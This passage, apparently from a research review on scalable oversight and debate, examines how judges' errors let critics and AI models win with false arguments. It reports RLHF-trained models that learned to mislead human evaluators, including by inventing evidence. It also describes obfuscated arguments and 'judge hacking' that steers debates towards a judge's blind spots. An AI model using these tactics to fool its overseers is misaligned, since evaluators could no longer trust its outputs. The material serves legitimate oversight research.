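| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Added length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each device, so none of the four reached statistical significance alone, and the data cannot show which works best. The figure for length is also hard to interpret because the longer versions contained an extra reason, and a judge may be right to give that some weight.

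The devices seem to have helped the second speaker a good deal but not the first. The first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, 67% of those in which the first speaker used a device, and 50% of those in which the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged plain debates, though, so the 71% is imprecise.

Judges were poor at noticing the devices. Some biased arguing was reported by 55% of those who read an altered debate and 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% could say which side had used a device, and 11% could say which device it was. Judges who correctly identified the side that had used a device voted for that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Spotting the device may have protected them. However, the questions came after the verdict, so they may instead have been quicker to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

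Confidence did not predict accuracy. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in Khan's experiment, who had verified quotations. Judges who had debated or judged debates before were no more accurate than others, and knowing about a particular device made no difference to whether it worked. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew little about them.

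### How far the detective result carries

The judges were right in only about 52% of cases, in both plain and altered debates, which is barely better than chance. The debates evidently gave them little basis for a decision, so rhetoric may have had more influence than it would in a dispute with decisive evidence.

One story, about a stolen necklace, did have a good physical clue, heel marks in a carpet. The false side pointed instead to a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Among the judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices. Across all four stories, judges who cited it chose the altered side 69% of the time.

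Gefei Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches and kept the other side's exactly as they were, so nobody in these debates pointed out a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant, as a live opponent might have. The 8.6 points are therefore best read as what one side can gain from rhetoric that the other side leaves unanswered. Carro and colleagues told both AI advocates to use persuasive rhetoric and to treat winning as the primary objective, and human judges still moved towards the truth.

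The altered debates were also selected for their ability to sway AI judges. A version went into the experiment only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none of them the other way. Versions that failed this test were rewritten until they passed. Ordinary jargon or padding probably sways judges less. But a critic can also test drafts on an AI model before submitting one, so the selected versions may fairly represent what a determined critic could produce.

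Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than any of the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. If order caused the difference, it should worry anyone who runs peer review, where the criticism always comes before the reply.

The gap may not be an effect of speaking order. The true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story, so the second pair may simply have been harder. The AI judges' results are a little evidence against that explanation. On the plain debates, the six models gave 5 right verdicts out of 12 for the first pair and 8 out of 12 for the second. But people and AI models may find different stories hard, and only an experiment that runs each story in both orders could settle the question.

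### Padding a review

The detective judges were members of the public with no stake in the outcome. Experts reading reviews in their own field should be harder to impress with extra words, and a randomized trial at the NeurIPS 2022 conference tested whether they are. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, chose ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each that contained nothing new. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out multiple-choice answers as full sentences, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

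They then asked 458 reviewers and area chairs, who had not handled these papers, to rate the quality of one review each. Each person was randomly assigned the original or the padded version. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded reviews 4.29. In random pairings of ratings for the two versions of the same review, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding raised ratings by 0.39 points among area chairs and 0.58 among reviewers.

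Evaluators also rated four qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for covering all the required aspects by 0.83, although the padded reviews covered nothing more. It raised the score for constructive feedback by 0.37 and the score for supporting evidence by 0.31. Even the score for understanding the paper rose by 0.25, perhaps because a copied abstract looks like a careful summary.

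The trial used only ten reviews, and its volunteer evaluators knew their ratings would have no consequences. It also measured opinions of whole reviews, so it does not show that padding makes a judge more likely to uphold a false objection. That effect is plausible, though. Most of the area chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed said they gave more weight to long, detailed reviews when reviewers disagreed, and chairs may not always distinguish detail from repetition.

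*WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two existing collections of rated reviews. A review's word count predicted its human ratings better than the share of its claims that came with evidence, which is what the raters were supposed to be looking for. In a set of 50 reviews rated on how well the reviewer supported the claims, the correlation with the ratings was 0.77 for word count and 0.45 for the share of claims with evidence. In a set of 509 reviews rated for objectivity, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.10. These are only correlations, and longer reviews may well contain better evidence.

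Ratings of reviews have some value. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that found more of the known flaws in a made-up manuscript. In Goldberg and colleagues' own data, two people who rated the same two reviews disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Authors judging their critics

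A judge might take an author's confident denial as evidence against a criticism, because the author has usually thought about the matter longer than anyone else. Goldberg and colleagues give some reason for caution. They asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers, and compared 418 pairs in which the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection.

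Reviews that favour acceptance might really be better, so in each pair the longer review could be at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, and outsiders' average ratings of the two had to be within one point of each other. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale and thought it better supported, by almost 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

Some of this gap may be legitimate. Authors can catch reviewers' mistakes that outsiders miss, and a reviewer who misreads a paper is presumably more likely to want it rejected. The matching also allowed outsiders' ratings to differ by as much as one point. But outsiders did not strongly favour positive reviews, so these explanations are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Authors had nothing to gain from their ratings, which suggests that many sincerely believe a hostile review is a bad one, so an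 author's sincerity is weak evidence that the objection is false.

### Training on approval

Padding and jargon are deliberate tricks, but persuasive errors can also develop unintentionally if a system learns from the approval of judges who make mistakes. The best-known demonstration, from 2024, used models that are very weak by current standards.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the model then learns to produce answers that the program scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can raise its score by producing more answers like these.

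When Wen and colleagues watched people check programs, the evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each one and relied on the results. The researchers therefore rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two humans' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and a program's actual correctness.

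Ten students with programming experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of programs that were correct barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time for the earlier programs and 45.7% of the time for the later ones. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of the earlier faulty programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

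The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the faulty programs had become harder to catch. Many passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, even when they failed most of the official ones. The code was also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students found it harder to follow the logic and depended more on their tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

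Wen and colleagues found the same effect when a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the text but only three minutes to decide. Training the model with a reward based on judgments of similar arguments raised their error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Training it with a reward based on general user preferences raised the error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. In one case, a model supported its answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

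In a further test, the researchers rewarded models for being correct. The answers improved, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding models for approval instead of correctness, not from training itself.

Newer training methods often replace human ratings with automatic checks, but these have gaps too. Gefei Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Helff and others, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, on how an incomplete checker can accept outputs that do not do the intended task. The programming experiment already worked partly this way, since its reward came from two tests. Its exact error rates are weak evidence about current models or about experts who have more than ten minutes. The way the faulty programs were accepted is more relevant today, because any judge who relies on a few predictable checks has the same weakness.

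### A flaw that nobody can find

In all of these cases, a better judge or a sharp opponent could have pointed to the mistake. Sometimes even the opponent cannot.

Suppose an author claims that 8,633 is prime. A critic knows a quick test. If *p* is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the number is not prime. But the critic can't tell from the test what divides it.

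The author answers with a 24-step argument that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, at least one of the 24 primes up to 92 would divide it, and the author says of each in turn that it does not. Only the step for 89 is false, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. The critic knows that there is a false step but not which one it is, and a judge who checks one step at random has only a 1 in 24 chance of finding it.

With a number this small, anyone with a calculator can check every step. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, uses the same idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. If the author says that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it, the critic cannot tell which half of the argument is wrong, whereas the honest side in the prime-counting debate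 that Irving and colleagues imagined always could. Splitting the problem again only repeats the difficulty.

In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, dishonest debaters made what they call obfuscated arguments, which are complicated and wrong but whose mistakes are hard to find. A judge can't reject every argument that is said to contain a hidden mistake, because a dishonest critic can also say that about a long, correct proof. In both cases, one side trusts a complicated argument, the other doesn't, and the judge sees step after step turn out to be fine.

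Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the factoring example would probably not fool a judge in practice, because the critic could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, were more troublesome. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one they were studying.

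In their recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest person would say, and it must give the answer real support if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

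Judges also need unrealistic precision to deal with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of the argument written out, each already had around 30 steps, and the two sides' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps all being right, it has a 74% chance of being true when each step is 99% certain, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% certain. A judge therefore has to distinguish 99% from 96% to know whether to believe the conclusion.

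Writing out an argument in full is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in a form that an AI system can check but far too long in a form that a human can check. Barnes and Christiano see a similar problem with human experts, who often have good reasons that they could not spell out step by step for a layperson.

How often this happens in real disputes is unknown. Barnes and Christiano describe cases but do not report a rate. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarizes a proposed solution, Irving says that later experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes acknowledges in the same discussion that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

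### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution designed for training AI systems. The critic only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false step as in ordinary debate.

One side, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. The prover gains points for correctly naming the direction of an error, in proportion to the error's size, and loses points for naming the wrong direction.

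In the dispute over 8,633, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 24 steps is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 23/24 chance of being true, and the conclusion that the number is prime has no chance at all. The prover has to pick a step and bet against that estimate. Suppose the prover says that 23/24 is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 1/24. If it is false, the prover loses 23/24. On average, the prover gains

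(23/24) × (1/24) − (1/24) × (23/24) = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives zero reward on average, so a prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot gain reward by hiding it. The only other reward goes to a prover whose opening answer matches the estimator's first estimate, and a false answer usually does not match.

An honest prover does better. If the estimator lies about the main claim, the lie must be exposed by the time a human rules on the final step. The rewards grow each round, so the honest prover eventually gains more than it lost earlier.

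Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero for each false answer while using only moderately more computation than the prover. The first version of the main theorem defined a stable argument incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### What the solution assumes

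The faulty definition concerns the most important assumption, that an honest prover can find an argument that does not depend too delicately on any small set of claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being reversed, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being reversed.

The paper's example of a robust argument is a majority of studies, such as 8 of 12 finding that a drug works. Reversing two of the eight would remove the majority, so the conclusion could fall if each supporting study had a 1 in 4 chance of reversal. ρ is therefore 4, and it stays at 4 for 1,200 studies split in the same proportion. In an argument where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. For the 24 steps about prime factors, a 1 in 24 chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion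 certainly false.

The procedure takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each stage. It therefore suits disputes about what a body of evidence shows better than disputes about a long proof, where one bad step invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable, since people should distrust any conclusion that depends on getting many rough judgments exactly right.

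The procedure will reject a true claim if the only arguments for it are fragile. Its protection against false claims does not depend on robustness, so it lowers the false acceptance rate but may also lower the true acceptance rate. Barnes objects, in the same online discussion, that this leaves her original examples unsolved. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every long and fragile argument, but the hard part was telling the honest ones from the others. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not shown that most questions have robust arguments in practice. They prove that such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the answer, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

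The two sides must also be about equally capable. The bet is unfair if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving says that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model, so it is doubtful that the procedure would work for a dispute between an expert and an outsider. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Each round can include only a few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims. The 24 steps in the example would therefore have to be spread over several rounds.

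In an early attempt to train AI models this way, Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) used questions about long texts and replaced the human judge with larger AI models. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or the debates stopped being informative. Guan and Hou conclude that even when honesty is the best strategy in a game, training may not find it. That conclusion is sensible, but the test was weak. Both debaters were tiny models, with one billion parameters, and the estimator trained only to give accurate probabilities, without the direct contest over points that the theory describes.

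The procedure still ends with a human ruling, which the proof assumes is correct. A commenter on the 2025 summary asked what would happen if people always rated unwelcome claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a systematic bias can break the method before the debate begins, and called it a big issue. His example was AI safety research, where people tend to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

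## How adjudicator error changes what a critic gains

A critic decides which objections to file based partly on the mistakes they expect the judge to make. They may file an objection they know is false if judges often uphold false ones, and they may keep quiet about a real error if judges often reject true ones. Simple algebra shows how often a judge has to err before either happens.

### The decision to file

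Suppose a critic thinks an objection has probability *p* of being valid. Filing it takes resources *c*, mostly time. If the judge upholds the objection, the critic gains *R*, which might be a bounty or a better reputation. If the judge rejects it, the critic loses *L*, perhaps a deposit or some credibility. For an AI critic in training, *R* and *L* are numbers the developers choose, and *c* is close to zero.

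Given the judge's true and false acceptance rates, *s* and *f*, the critic's chance of winning is

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

On average, filing earns *aR* − (1 − *a*)*L* − *c*. This is positive when

*a* > (*L* + *c*) / (*R* + *L*).

For the chair in the earlier example, *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.20. If *R* = 10, *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is 1.5/11, or about 0.14. A critic who knows that an objection is false still wins 20% of the time, so filing it earns 0.7 on average, compared with 7.85 for an objection known to be valid. With these stakes, a critic who cares only about the payoff should file every objection that comes to mind.

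This critic also has no reason to check a draft objection before filing it, because the critic would still gain by filing it even if the check showed that it was false.

With *L* = 3, the threshold rises to 3.5/13, or about 0.27, and a critic loses 0.9 by filing an objection they know to be false. Filing now pays off only if *p* exceeds about 0.11, so a critic who sees one chance in eight of being right will still file.

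| Loss if rejected (*L*) | Threshold for *a* | Belief needed to file (*p*) | Average gain, known to be valid | Average gain, known to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | none | 7.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 7.55 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 7.25 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 6.50 | −6.50 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 5.00 | −14.50 |

In this example, the loss has to be as large as the reward before critics file only the objections they think are more likely right than wrong.

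The experiments with stories give a rough idea of what human error rates would mean here. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the wrong answer won 16% of debates, and consultants arguing for it won 40% of the time. If those were the rates at which judges accepted false objections, and *L* were 1, a false objection would earn about 0.3 when an opponent could answer it and 2.9 when nobody could. To remove the profit, *L* would have to be about 1.3 in the first case and 5.8 in the second. Choosing between two answers about a story differs from ruling on an objection, but the comparison suggests that a right of reply can replace much of the penalty.

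In the model, the critic knows the judge's error rates and has no scruples. Many reviewers would not file an objection they knew to be false, however much they stood to gain, and a conference reviewer gains or loses little when a chair adopts or ignores a point. The model fits bounty schemes better than conference review, and it fits the training of AI critics best.

### The reward for being right

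A valid objection wins with probability *s* and an invalid one with probability *f*. Winning instead of losing is worth *R* + *L*, since the critic gets the reward and avoids the loss. Making an objection valid therefore adds

(*s* − *f*)(*R* + *L*)

to what the critic can expect. The first factor is Youden's index. With the original stakes, the product is 0.65 × 11, or 7.15.

Suppose an afternoon of careful reading would raise the chance that an objection is valid from 0.3 to 0.9. The critic would gain 0.6 × 7.15, or about 4.3, and should do the reading if they value the afternoon at less than that. The same reading would gain them only 1.3 before a worse judge, with *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.35, and nothing if the index is zero, however high the stakes.

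The critic could instead spend the afternoon on presentation. In the detective-story experiment by Gefei Liu and colleagues, rhetorical devices moved verdicts by about 8.6 percentage points. Here, a critic would gain 0.95 from a shift of that size, as much as from raising *p* by 13 points, and would gain the same even if the objection were false. A competent opponent would probably reduce the effect.

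Presentation may matter more where judges do little checking. In the 2021 NeurIPS data, an issue raised by a single reviewer was about equally likely to reach the chair's note whether the AI checker had upheld or refuted it. If reaching the note counted as winning, a reviewer would gain almost nothing by being right. These figures are doubtful, but they are the closest thing to a measurement of how much human critics gain by being right.

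### The same result in law

Economists had already worked out how court errors affect incentives. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) reviews this work, including Png's 1986 paper on judicial error and *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989). In these models, a person either obeys a rule or breaks it, and the court sometimes misjudges which. Punishing people who obeyed makes obeying less attractive, and clearing people who broke the rule makes breaking it more attractive, so both errors reduce compliance.

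Suppose the fine is 1,000, and everyone concerned ends up in court. The court clears 20% of the people who broke the rule and fines 15% of those who obeyed it. Breaking the rule then costs 800 on average and obeying it costs 150, so obedience saves 650. A factory owner who would have to spend 700 on safety equipment would buy it if the court were perfect, but not if the court made these errors. In general, obedience saves

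(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂) × fine,

where *e*₁ is the chance of clearing a guilty person and *e*₂ is the chance of punishing an innocent one. The incentive shrinks with the sum of the two error rates, and a ten-point cut in either adds 100 to it.

For a critic, filing a valid objection corresponds to obeying the rule, and filing a false one corresponds to breaking it. Upholding a false objection is like acquitting a guilty person, so *e*₁ = *f*. Rejecting a valid objection is like punishing an innocent person, so *e*₂ = 1 − *s*. Then 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ = *s* − *f*, the same index as before.

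Strictness alone is therefore a poor remedy. A chair who rejects almost everything might have *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05. With the original stakes, a critic no longer gains from raising false objections, but the gain from raising a sound one falls from 7.15 to 2.75.

Wrongful punishment can make people more careful in another kind of model, where they choose how much care to take. Schwartz uses the example of a driver who does not know what speed a court will consider reasonable. If losing in court means paying for all the harm from an accident, the driver has reason to drive more slowly than necessary. Other scholars reply that the driver has no such reason if the court charges only for harm that driving more slowly would have prevented.

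Critics also decide how much evidence to attach. A critic who fears an unfair rejection may write three pages where one sentence and a page number would do. The extra detail can help the judge, but writing it takes time that the critic could have spent looking for other errors.

Because the incentive is the product of accuracy and stakes, higher stakes can make up for a less accurate judge, but they have side effects for critics. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, study how error affects the best size of a penalty and the best probability of imposing one. If *s* is now 0.60 and *f* is 0.275, the index falls by half, to 0.325, and doubling *R* + *L* from 11 to 22 restores the old reward for being right. If the increase all goes into *R*, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and false objections become much more profitable. If it all goes into *L*, few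 people would file, because even a critic who is certain of being right earns only 0.7 on average and loses 12.5 four times out of ten.

Schwartz concluded that the legal models had produced neither useful predictions nor a basis for specific reforms, because there was little evidence of how often courts err or how people respond. The critic's model has a similar weakness in peer review, where *R* and *L* are hard to estimate. It gives the direction of an effect much more reliably than the size.

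### Valid objections that nobody files

The true acceptance rate is an average, and judges accept some kinds of valid objection much less often than others. A judge can confirm that a table is missing in a minute, but may never understand an objection to a subtle step in a proof.

Suppose judges uphold only 30% of valid objections of the second kind. A critic who is certain of being right then gains an average of 1.8 per objection when *L* = 1 and 0.4 when *L* = 3, but loses an average of 1 when *L* = 5. A penalty meant to discourage guessing can therefore also deter critics who are certain they are right.

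The critic also has to find the flaw. Suppose the effort of searching is equivalent to a loss of 5. If judges uphold such objections 85% of the time, a flaw is worth 7.85 once found, so the search is worthwhile. If they uphold 40%, it is worth 2.9, and a critic motivated only by gain won't look. The break-even acceptance rate is about 59% if every search succeeds, and higher if some fail. Below that rate, such critics will turn to missing baselines instead, which are easy to find and prove.

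Acceptance rates this low are plausible for some technical work, since most of the mathematicians in Inglis's study who had accepted the calculus proof still accepted it after seeing an objection. Obfuscated arguments are even worse for critics, who may be unable to say where the flaw is.

An audit of a judge's past decisions won't reveal this harm, because an objection that nobody files never leads to a wrong ruling.

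When honest critics give up, the judge's caution can also look justified. Imagine 100 objections to difficult proofs, half of them valid, and a judge with *s* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.20. The judge upholds 20 valid objections and 10 false ones, so two thirds of the upheld objections are right. Suppose most of the honest critics then give up, leaving 10 valid objections and the same 50 false ones. The judge upholds 4 valid objections and 10 false ones, so only 29% of the upheld objections are right. A judge who noticed the decline might reasonably become more suspicious of objections to difficult proofs, which would drive away more honest critics.

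Authors can take advantage of this. Schwartz points out that victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs, so a potential defendant benefits from reducing the victims' chance of winning. In his example, the defendant does this by driving more carefully, which is good for everyone. An author can also discourage objections by doing careful work, but withholding the data or writing obscurely may have the same effect. With *L* = 1, once the chance of upholding a valid objection falls below 14%, a critic who thinks only of the payoff will not object.

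### Many attempts

A low false acceptance rate gives less protection when a critic can keep trying. If a judge upholds 10% of false objections, and a critic files ten of them with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a rejected objection, *L*, and the effort of writing one, *c*. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, each attempt loses 0.4 on average, so ten attempts lose an average of 4 despite the good chance of a win. With no penalty and an effort of 0.05, as might be the case for an AI critic, each attempt gains 0.95 on average. Human reviewers are often in a similar position, since a chair who finds a point unconvincing usually leaves it out of the note.

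False objections can hurt an author even when the critic makes no profit. If one upheld objection is enough to get a paper rejected, and the judge accepts 10% of false objections, then ten false objections will get a sound paper rejected 65% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the judge's false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.5%. None of the human judges in the experiments with stories came close to that rate, though their questions were hard.

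The calculation holds only if the outcomes are independent. Ten rewordings of one false objection, sent to the same judge, are much less likely to succeed than ten different ones, because a judge who has seen why the first version is wrong will probably reject the rest. Varying the objections also shows the critic what kinds of mistake the judge tends to make.

### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same 10% false acceptance rate can be very different for a critic to face. The first has a 10% chance of being fooled by any false objection, perhaps because of occasional lapses of attention, and a critic can do nothing to improve those odds. The second upholds 73% of one kind of false objection, perhaps the kind that uses a statistical argument that sounds right, and only 3% of the rest. If that kind makes up one in ten false objections, the average is still 10%.

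With the original stakes, a false objection loses 0.4 on average when the first judge decides it. When the second judge decides, a critic who knows that judge's weakness earns 6.5 by exploiting it, which is close to the 7.85 for a valid objection and doesn't require finding a real flaw.

Adding judges helps with random error and can make the systematic kind worse. The table assumes that all three judges have the same weakness but otherwise make their mistakes independently:

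| False objections | Upheld by one judge | Upheld by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with random error only | 10% | 2.8% |
| Judges with a shared weakness, average | 10% | 8.4% |
| – the kind they are weak on | 73% | 82% |
| – all other kinds | 3% | 0.3% |

An evaluation that used a representative set of false objections would show a small improvement in the second row, from 10% to 8.4%, but a critic who exploited the weakness would win more often than before.

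A critic can find a judge's weakness quickly. Suppose false objections come in ten equally common kinds, and the critic files three of each with a single judge. On average, the critic loses about 12 in total over the 30 attempts, and there is an 82% chance that at least two of the three objections of the kind the judge is weak on succeed. Two more objections of that kind recover the whole loss on average. If the critic can practise on a similar judge in private, the critic avoids the initial loss too.

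*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as reasons human supervisors might make systematic errors.

AI judges can be predictable in what they check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges evaluated answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge endorsed a wrong answer, depending on the models and the format, it had accepted the proposed rule and tried it only on the proposer's own worked examples. A proposer who knew this would only have to choose examples that the wrong rule could handle. When judges endorsed wrong answers to programming problems, they had run only the advocates' test cases 35% to 70% of the time.

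Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about a subject. Among three-judge panels of a single model, judges given a true belief were right 97.1% of the time after reading a debate, and those given a false one were right 3.9% of the time. Overall accuracy was about one half, which looks like guessing, but an advocate of a false statement who knew what each judge believed could have predicted nearly every verdict. A real critic would have to discover these beliefs, which the researchers had planted.

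### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

The cognitive scientist Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate remains vulnerable if the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Debate was meant to make even a weak judge hard to fool by having an opponent expose every lie. He sees AI oversight as a hard version of the principal–agent problem, in which one party supervises another whose interests differ. The AI systems are more capable than their human supervisors and do not share their norms or incentives, and people can check only a fraction of the systems' work.

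*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, is a longer treatment. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, a dishonest advocate has some control over which small question the judge finally decides. If the judge wrongly believed that 91 was prime, the dishonest advocate could arrange the false figures so that the disagreement ended at 91, and the opponent would lose despite having found the lie.

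Random errors by the judge would help the dishonest advocate less, because a judge who misjudged one number in a hundred at random would nearly always catch the lie, wherever the advocate put it.

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate. He expects this to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that it can amplify a bias they share, as in the table above. Consistent with this warning, Carro and colleagues found that when most members of an AI panel had the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error.

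Voting helped the human judges in that study, but this does not show how a jury would cope with an advocate looking for the jury's weaknesses. The experimenters assigned the statements in advance, so the advocates could not search for false claims that people are especially likely to believe. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore measure average performance, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider worst-case performance crucial.

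*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK institute, explains why a low average error rate can be misleading. Suppose people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may produce a very different set of questions, and if 60% of their debates end on questions from that 1%, the judges will be wrong at least 60% of the time. Similarly, a judge's *s* and *f* are measured on the objections used in the test and may not hold for the ones that critics file later.

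The post proposes a rule for debates in which one side, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses in advance a set of questions on which he does not trust the judge, up to a small share, ε, of all questions. If the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. In theory, if both sides have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives errors on any set of that size.

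A false claim that depends on a small blind spot would then fail, since Bob could put the blind spot in his set. But some true claims would fail too. A commenter points out that the answers relevant to a particular claim may cover only a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to override all of them. If so, the rule would lower the false acceptance rate but also reject valid claims with narrow support, as a large penalty does.

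Developers also have to decide whether ε is a share of the questions people normally face or of those that debates reach. They can observe the second set by watching trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong on it. Another commenter asked how anyone could verify such an assumption when many of the questions have no answer key. The reply suggested that developers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions and compare the answers. Or they could raise ε until the procedure stopped being useful for the work at hand, then lower it slightly, which the reply admitted "isn't amazing".

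## What AI critics learn from a judge that makes mistakes

An AI critic in training makes thousands of objections and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that win, so it can learn by trial how often a judge is wrong, which a human critic has to guess. With one exception, the judges in the experiments below are AI models. Two of the experiments trained a solver and a critic together. In both, the main judge was weaker than the critic, to represent people who have to supervise a system more capable than themselves.

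The exception, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), is the closest case with human judges. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then ranked AI-written critiques of the altered programs, and the critics learned from the rankings. Longer critiques tended to be better at catching the inserted bug and covering everything important, but they also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. The contractors were told to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, so they had to weigh these qualities against each other.

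The contractors also knew at least one right answer in advance, because each had planted a bug and written an explanation of it. An editor or area chair has no known answer to check against and would find it harder to tell a thorough critique from one full of false alarms.

### How the training works

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but with an AI model's verdicts in place of human ratings. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic replies to it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge does not change during training.

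The solver and the critic were the same model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. Each could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems when the researchers tested it as a solver. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

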